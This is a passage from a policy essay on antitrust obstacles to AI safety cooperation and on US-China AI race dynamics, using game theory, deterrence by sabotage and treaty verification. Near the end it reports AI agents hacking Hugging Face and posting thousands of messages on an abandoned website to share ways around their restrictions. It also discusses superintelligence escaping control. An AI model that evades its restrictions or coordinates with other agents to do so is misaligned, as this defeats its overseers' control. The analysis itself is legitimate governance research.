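Supporters argue that legal fears are already preventing useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. His testimony is good evidence that lawyers are limiting what companies discuss, but not that the companies would agree to slow down if the lawyers dropped their objections. The essay's writers helped develop the proposal behind the bill.

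### Lawful routes

The companies have other ways to cooperate, though few would protect a pause. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

| Route | What it protects | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review or FTC advisory opinion | Tells companies how the agency views a specific plan; doesn't stop private or state lawsuits | Often months |
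| Registered research joint venture | Guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses; excludes limits on output | Short once the companies have a contract and file a notice |
| Standards body | Gives the body similar protection, but not the companies that take part | Often years |
| New agency guidelines | Explain how the agencies would judge cooperation; don't bind private plaintiffs | In preparation in July 2026 |
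| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defence in court for actions under a government-supervised plan | Months |
| Law requiring a pause | Protects companies that do what it requires | Depends on Congress |

The government can complete business reviews quickly when it wants to. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within a week. But a review of a pause agreement would give the companies only partial protection, because the subscribers who sued in September could sue over the same conduct.

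A research joint venture is much better suited to shared tests than to a pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint experiments and exchanges of research information. Just Security objects that this law generally requires a formal contract, while safety researchers may need to talk to each other immediately. The companies could sign a general contract in advance, but it wouldn't cover a danger they hadn't foreseen.

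Standards bodies could let more companies help write the tests, but a dominant group can take control of these bodies. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote against plastic conduit. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but it also competed with steel at a lower price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law.

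The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines had a "safety zone" for companies with a combined market share of at most 20 percent, and another for joint research when at least three independent efforts could replace it. The leading AI companies would probably have been too large for the first, and a pause by all of them would leave no independent efforts at the frontier. The agencies were working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

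Government encouragement alone does not protect rivals from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had broken the law by jointly buying surplus petrol to support its price, and that they would have had no immunity even if officials had tacitly approved. Agreements under the Defense Production Act do offer protection, because the government formally supervises them. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to coordinate medical supplies. A president could try using one for AI without a new law, but Trump opposes slowing development. The White House accord of September 2026 gives companies no comparable protection.

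Companies may legally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The September plaintiffs don't object to this. A company that wants a binding slowdown can therefore campaign for one with its rivals at little legal risk, but it may wait years for the result.

### The European Union

A joint pause would also be suspect under European law, but companies would have more scope to defend it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can justify even a serious restriction if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A pause by every frontier developer might fail the last condition.

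In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to stop producing and importing the least efficient models, partly because less pollution would benefit society. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI developers to withhold models that fail a safety test resembles the first case. An agreement to limit how fast they improve their models is closer to the second, even if it is meant to prevent harm.

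The EU has less need for agreements on testing, because Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Its top competition official thinks that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American antitrust exemption would not protect an agreed slowdown that restricted competition in Europe, so companies selling models there would have to comply with both American and EU competition law.

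### A safety measure or a cartel

A cartel and a sincere safety agreement could have the same terms. Suppose two companies each earn $12 billion a year from their current models and could each spend $5 billion on a better one. If both spend the money, neither gains customers from the other, so each ends up with $7 billion. If they agree not to, each keeps $12 billion and customers don't get the better model. The companies would profit from this agreement whether or not the new models were dangerous, so their willingness to sign it is weak evidence of danger.

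Supporters of coordination answer that competition protects customers, who can switch to a better product, but not a stranger whose hospital loses power in an AI cyberattack. Felstead similarly says a court might be more lenient toward agreements that address catastrophic risks, because those risks fall largely on people outside any transaction. A slowdown also leaves current models on sale, whereas an ordinary cartel raises the price of what people already buy.

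Harm to outsiders is a better argument for public regulation than for a private agreement, because the companies don't represent the people they endanger. The lead lawyer in the September suit says AI could kill everyone if powerful companies control safety through self-serving agreements. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to organise safety talks until political leaders act.

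In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition law specialists about coordinated slowdowns. Most of them also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. Another thought developers had such poor incentives that the government should regulate them in advance.

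The cartel objection is strong against a private agreement on pace, in which the companies would decide how little to compete, but much weaker against shared tests. Critics who raise it still have to explain who should set the pace if the companies may not. In 2026 the Trump administration opposed both binding limits and an exemption from competition law, so companies could slow down on their own but had no legally secure way to do so together.

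### Whether an exemption would calm the fear

An exemption from competition law could reassure people who fear an accident but alarm those who fear the companies' power. About three quarters of Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies, and private talks among those leaders would give them another reason for distrust. Pollsters would learn more by asking the same people about an exemption with public oversight and one without it.

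The effect on a developer would depend on whether it had joined the agreement. Members could check on each other and would have less to fear. A start-up outside might fear that the large companies would write tests it couldn't afford, or persuade chip suppliers and customers to avoid anyone who hadn't signed. Falling behind would then hurt it more, and it might race harder to become too important to exclude. Chinese developers might also see the agreement as American companies protecting their lead, particularly if the exemption covered joint action against distillation.

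The safeguards in an exemption would therefore affect how much fear it caused. Schiff and Banks' bill has some of the important ones:

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | In the July bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Each limit must address a specific danger | A general agreement to compete less | Yes |
| Companies must prove their purpose | False safety claims | Yes |
| The government can go to court | Agreements that increase the danger | Yes |
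| Explicit ban on fixing prices and dividing markets | A pause that becomes an ordinary cartel | Only for information sharing |
| Public notice of each limit | Secret deals | No, the notices stay confidential |
| Expiry date for each limit | A pause that outlasts the danger | No |
| Equal terms for new developers | Tests that keep competitors out | No |

The missing ban on price-fixing may matter less than it seems, because companies that fixed prices would struggle to prove they had acted almost entirely for safety. Confidential notices are a bigger problem. Some details have to stay secret, such as how to make a model attack a power station, but the government could publish which companies had agreed to a limit, how long it would last and what the companies could still do.

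A safety limit also does not have to stop companies from selling their existing models, cutting prices or winning each other's customers. If the limit applied only above a measured level of danger, a start-up with a weaker model could keep improving the model until it reached that level. An independent evaluator would have to set and apply the threshold, since the leading companies would profit from setting it just below a competitor's next model.

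## Whether the United States and China must race

The United States and China could agree to slow AI development together without breaking any law, whereas American companies that made the same agreement may end up in court. But neither country could sue the other for cheating. The countries may also have more to lose from falling behind than companies do, because a rival's lead in AI could give it a military advantage.

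### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that all want peace may still arm against each other. No authority stands above them, so each has to protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any country with a coast. Governments also can't bind their successors, so a rival that is peaceful now may not stay peaceful.

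Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives this dilemma most strongly. In the two-developer game, the harm from being exploited is the cost of lagging (L). A state that can survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in their affairs. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, supporters of a crash programme thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe, while opponents thought the United States could fall behind for a time and still be safe. People disagree in much the same way about whether a country could safely fall behind in AI.

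Officials can also forget that restraint is an option. In 1903 a British army memo on railways near the Persian–Afghan border described what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Comparing only winning the AI race with losing it is the same mistake, because it leaves out the possibility that neither country races.

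According to Jervis, cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack, and when rivals can tell which of the two a state is preparing for:

| | Rivals can't tell defence from attack | Rivals can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | Most dangerous, because even a peaceful state has to threaten others | An aggressor may win, but its preparations give a warning |
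| **Defence has the advantage** | States alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe | Safest |

Much of AI seems to belong in the most dangerous group. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, and attackers have the advantage if users install updates slowly. A data centre that trains such a model looks much like one that serves customers. Even a missile shield can threaten other countries, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972 for this reason. But some uses of AI, such as detecting epidemics early, protect one country without endangering another, so governments could invest in them without alarming anyone.

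### The case for winning first

The best argument for racing is that nobody can guarantee that the other side will stop. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If that is true, a country that holds back is relying on a rival's promise for its independence. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the fear of cheating is reasonable. NIPP, an American security think tank, argues that the United States was far too slow to recognise that China wants to change the international order.

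Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they show how a cautious government could decide to race. Suppose American leaders think their own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. Leaders who consider domination as bad as extinction will choose the 10 percent risk. To change their minds, a treaty would have to reduce the danger from China to less than 10 percent.

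This calculation assumes that China would do nothing while the United States finished its project.

### A prize worth attacking for

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that China would not wait for the United States to build superintelligence. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, an American project would threaten China's survival, and a limited attack on data centres might look less dangerous than letting the Americans finish. They see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, none of them promising. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, which would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but in a race that close the United States would have no time to spare for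 safety.

Spying makes the trap worse. If China can steal the results, the United States gains little by racing, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. Even a successful project might not protect American democracy, because the few people who controlled the AI would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

History gives this argument only moderate support. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't. Attacking an American data centre would be at least as risky, although a cyberattack might be easier to deny.

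Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps these last two numbers, which contradicts the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

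That low figure assumes that losing the race is only slightly worse than racing (0 instead of 1), which is hard to reconcile with a decisive prize. If a state that holds back alone gets −5, it needs to be 43 percent sure that its rival will also hold back, and at −20 it needs to be 72 percent sure. A decisive prize increases both the value of a joint halt and the fear of cheating.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the two-developer game, restraint is the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if the gain from leading and the loss from lagging are both below 3. If the loss from lagging is 10 and the gain from leading is only 1, each side has to be about 78 percent sure that the other will show restraint, as in the earlier example.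 Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts this condition and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly address cheating in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, and their case for restraint depends on its claim that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

The case also depends on how much each government wants to dominate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, assumes that winning is as good for one side as losing is bad. For example, let the present situation be worth 0, winning 10, losing −10 and a disaster −30. If superintelligence causes a disaster with probability r, a state that races alone can expect

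10(1 − r) − 30r.

This is negative only if r is more than 25 percent. At a lower risk, each state would like to race while the other holds back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But winning is worth 0 to a government that only wants to be safe, so any risk of disaster is a reason not to race alone. Katzke and Futerman assume governments of this kind. A leader who also wants to reshape the world might hold back only if the danger were much greater.

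Repeated dealings can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish cheating later. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. But the threat of later punishment does not deter cheating if one round of it gives a state a decisive advantage.

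### Deterrence by sabotage

States that don't trust each other might also restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could let one of them dominate the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. It argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage.

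A state would start by spying, for instance by breaking into a company's internal messages. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and the developer might mistake the damage for ordinary bugs. If this sabotage failed, the state could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but construction would take three to five times as long, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the site.

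Sabotage can change the arms-race version of the two-developer game. Suppose a state that holds back has an 80 percent chance of stopping a lone racer in time. If it succeeds, it gets 10, and the racer gets 8 because it has wasted its money. The racer can then expect

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 17 = 9.8,

slightly less than the 10 it would get by holding back. Its rival can expect 7.4, which is better than the 4 each side gets if both race. Holding back is now the best choice whatever the other side does.

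If sabotage has only a 50 percent chance of success, the racer can expect 12.5 and its rival 3.5, so both should race. Sabotage could also provoke retaliation. If the resulting conflict leaves each side 10 worse off, a state that holds back while its rival races can expect −0.6, even if sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success. It would do better to race too, so the states are back in an assurance game.

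*Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence could become unstable if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, because states could then threaten only missile strikes. Each government would also have to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. AI is already speeding up research inside ordinary companies, so there may be no obvious moment to act, and a mistaken attack on a commercial data centre could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that the argument for deterrence also requires great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon is unlikely to risk a war over it.

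Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also propose inspections and jointly controlled off-switches. These precautions are sensible but hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, yet their own system becomes much safer with verification. If the two countries can agree on inspections and off-switches, they may also be able to agree on a limit.

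### Competing without a finish line

All of these arguments treat a decisive lead as a real possibility. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that there is anything to win, because AI keeps improving, competitors copy each advance, and no threshold gives permanent power to the country that reaches it first. On this view, the United States should compete with China over who uses AI best.

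Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks China is already doing this. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. Companies in China also install 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Low prices explain some of the popularity of Chinese models, and robot installations are weak evidence of who could build superintelligence, but both figures suggest that AI is spreading quickly through Chinese industry.

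Armed forces also take time to adopt new models, so a lead of a few months could disappear before they could use it. Graylin notes that American certification for classified military work can take over a year. He cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a 20-month-old Claude model.

Graylin describes the situation as a stag hunt in which the United States chases superintelligence, the stag, while China catches hares by putting today's AI to use. But nobody can catch the stag alone in a stag hunt, so the comparison fails if an American company could build superintelligence without China's help. Graylin's case therefore depends on his claim that leads don't last, a claim he made before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A country can also pursue adoption and superintelligence at the same time, so China's success with adoption doesn't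 prove that it has no interest in superintelligence.

Wide adoption of AI could still make a race less likely. A country with a strong economy and well-protected computer networks has less to fear if a rival develops a better model.

### Sharing the best model

Governments could also agree not to race. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race. They conclude that the closer the United States and China are in AI development, the more reason they have to cooperate.

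The analogy gives a country that is far ahead no reason to stop. Goldstein and Salib accept that each step further ahead may be worth more than the last, but argue that the first steps away from a tie are worth little. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow quickly, and even rivals who are tied may think the first step is worth taking.

Any number of countries can use the same AI model, because it is software and copying it costs almost nothing. If the leader gave its rival every new model, being second would do the rival little harm. In the arms-race game, sharing might reduce both the gain from leading and the loss from lagging from 10 to 2, which would make Slow the best choice for both countries.

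But a state that promised to share could hand over one model and secretly keep a better one. It would still gain 10, and its partner would still lose 10. If the partner thinks the chance of this is above 12.5 percent, its expected loss from lagging rises above 3, and it no longer has a reason to hold back, whatever the other side does.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib try to solve this problem with a laboratory that both governments would own and keep ahead of all others. It might be formed by merging OpenAI and DeepSeek, and would have the best researchers and the most computing power. Each country would get its own version of every model and roughly half of the computing power for running them, so neither could fall behind as long as the laboratory stayed ahead.

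However, a secret project could start from the laboratory's newest model and methods and improve on them, so the two governments would still need to monitor each other. The proposal also looks unlikely to be adopted in a year when American companies were working together to stop Chinese firms from copying their models.

More modestly, the leader could promise not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. In the strategy games of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, good outcomes often required a similar guarantee. But a later president could break the promise, as Jervis's point about successors implies.

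China may want more than a promise before it agrees to slow down, because an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. China can also apply pressure, since it controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earth mineral supply and has already restricted exports, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

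### What inspectors could check

Inspections have to expose cheating without revealing secrets that would endanger the inspected country. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that this is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't part of the wider economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result.

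Some promises would be much easier to check than others:

| Promise | How a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centre above a certain size | Satellites, power use, chip purchases | Doesn't show what existing data centres are doing |
| Existing chips only serve customers | Resident inspectors, monitoring built into chips | May expose commercial or military secrets |
| No better model kept secret | Auditors, whistleblowers, spies | A small team can hide a model, which is only a set of files |
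| No research of a forbidden kind | Interviews, research records, whistleblowers | Ideas leave little physical evidence |
| No attempt to dominate others with AI | Nothing reliable | Intentions change |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the size of training runs and dangerous research. Limits on size alone would weaken over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a secret project with a hundredth of the computing power that the treaty allows can match today's largest permitted model in a little over four years. A limit on research would slow that decline, but it is one of the hardest limits to verify.

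In verifying an agreement, speed matters as much as accuracy. A rival would probably notice a new data centre while it was being built, but switching existing chips from serving customers to training would take much less time. Occasional visits might miss the change, so inspectors would need continuing access. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could read a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied, so that no human inspector would learn secrets and perhaps leak them. Each government would first have to be satisfied that the other had not tampered with the AI inspectors.

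### What the two governments want

The American government says it wants to win but has been less clear about what winning means. It promised global dominance in its 2025 plan, and China is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes the administration as aggressively dismissing global governance of AI. But NIPP complains that the plan mentions China only twice and reflects little concern about the country's political goals. Much of the plan is about selling American technology abroad, which is closer to Graylin's contest over adoption than to a race for superintelligence.

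Chinese policy puts more emphasis on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A month earlier, the government had released a plan for global AI governance. Graylin also points out that after the United States allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese companies still needed their own government's approval to buy them. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within a year or two would probably want those chips at once, though it might accept a short delay to build up its own chip industry. China also still aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a secret project would not appear in public plans.

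The two governments have talked about AI before, with limited results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva as a mismatch. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings says the two sides had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already wanted this restraint for its own reasons. The agreement falls at the utility end of the scale, where each side would hold back regardless of what the other did, so it is little evidence of whether they could accept a limit that one of them would like to break.

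In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. By September, the year's accidents had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Each government still saw the other as the problem, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Yet some of the most alarming incidents did not involve China. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, notes that the agents that hacked Hugging Face were American, as were those that posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German website to share ways around their restrictions.

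On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help the signers avoid repeating each other's accidents, but the Call gives neither the United States nor China any assurance about what the other is building.

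The two countries could still cooperate on safety without slowing down, which could make a race less dangerous. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor shares its models. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together to prevent accidental nuclear explosions while they kept building weapons.
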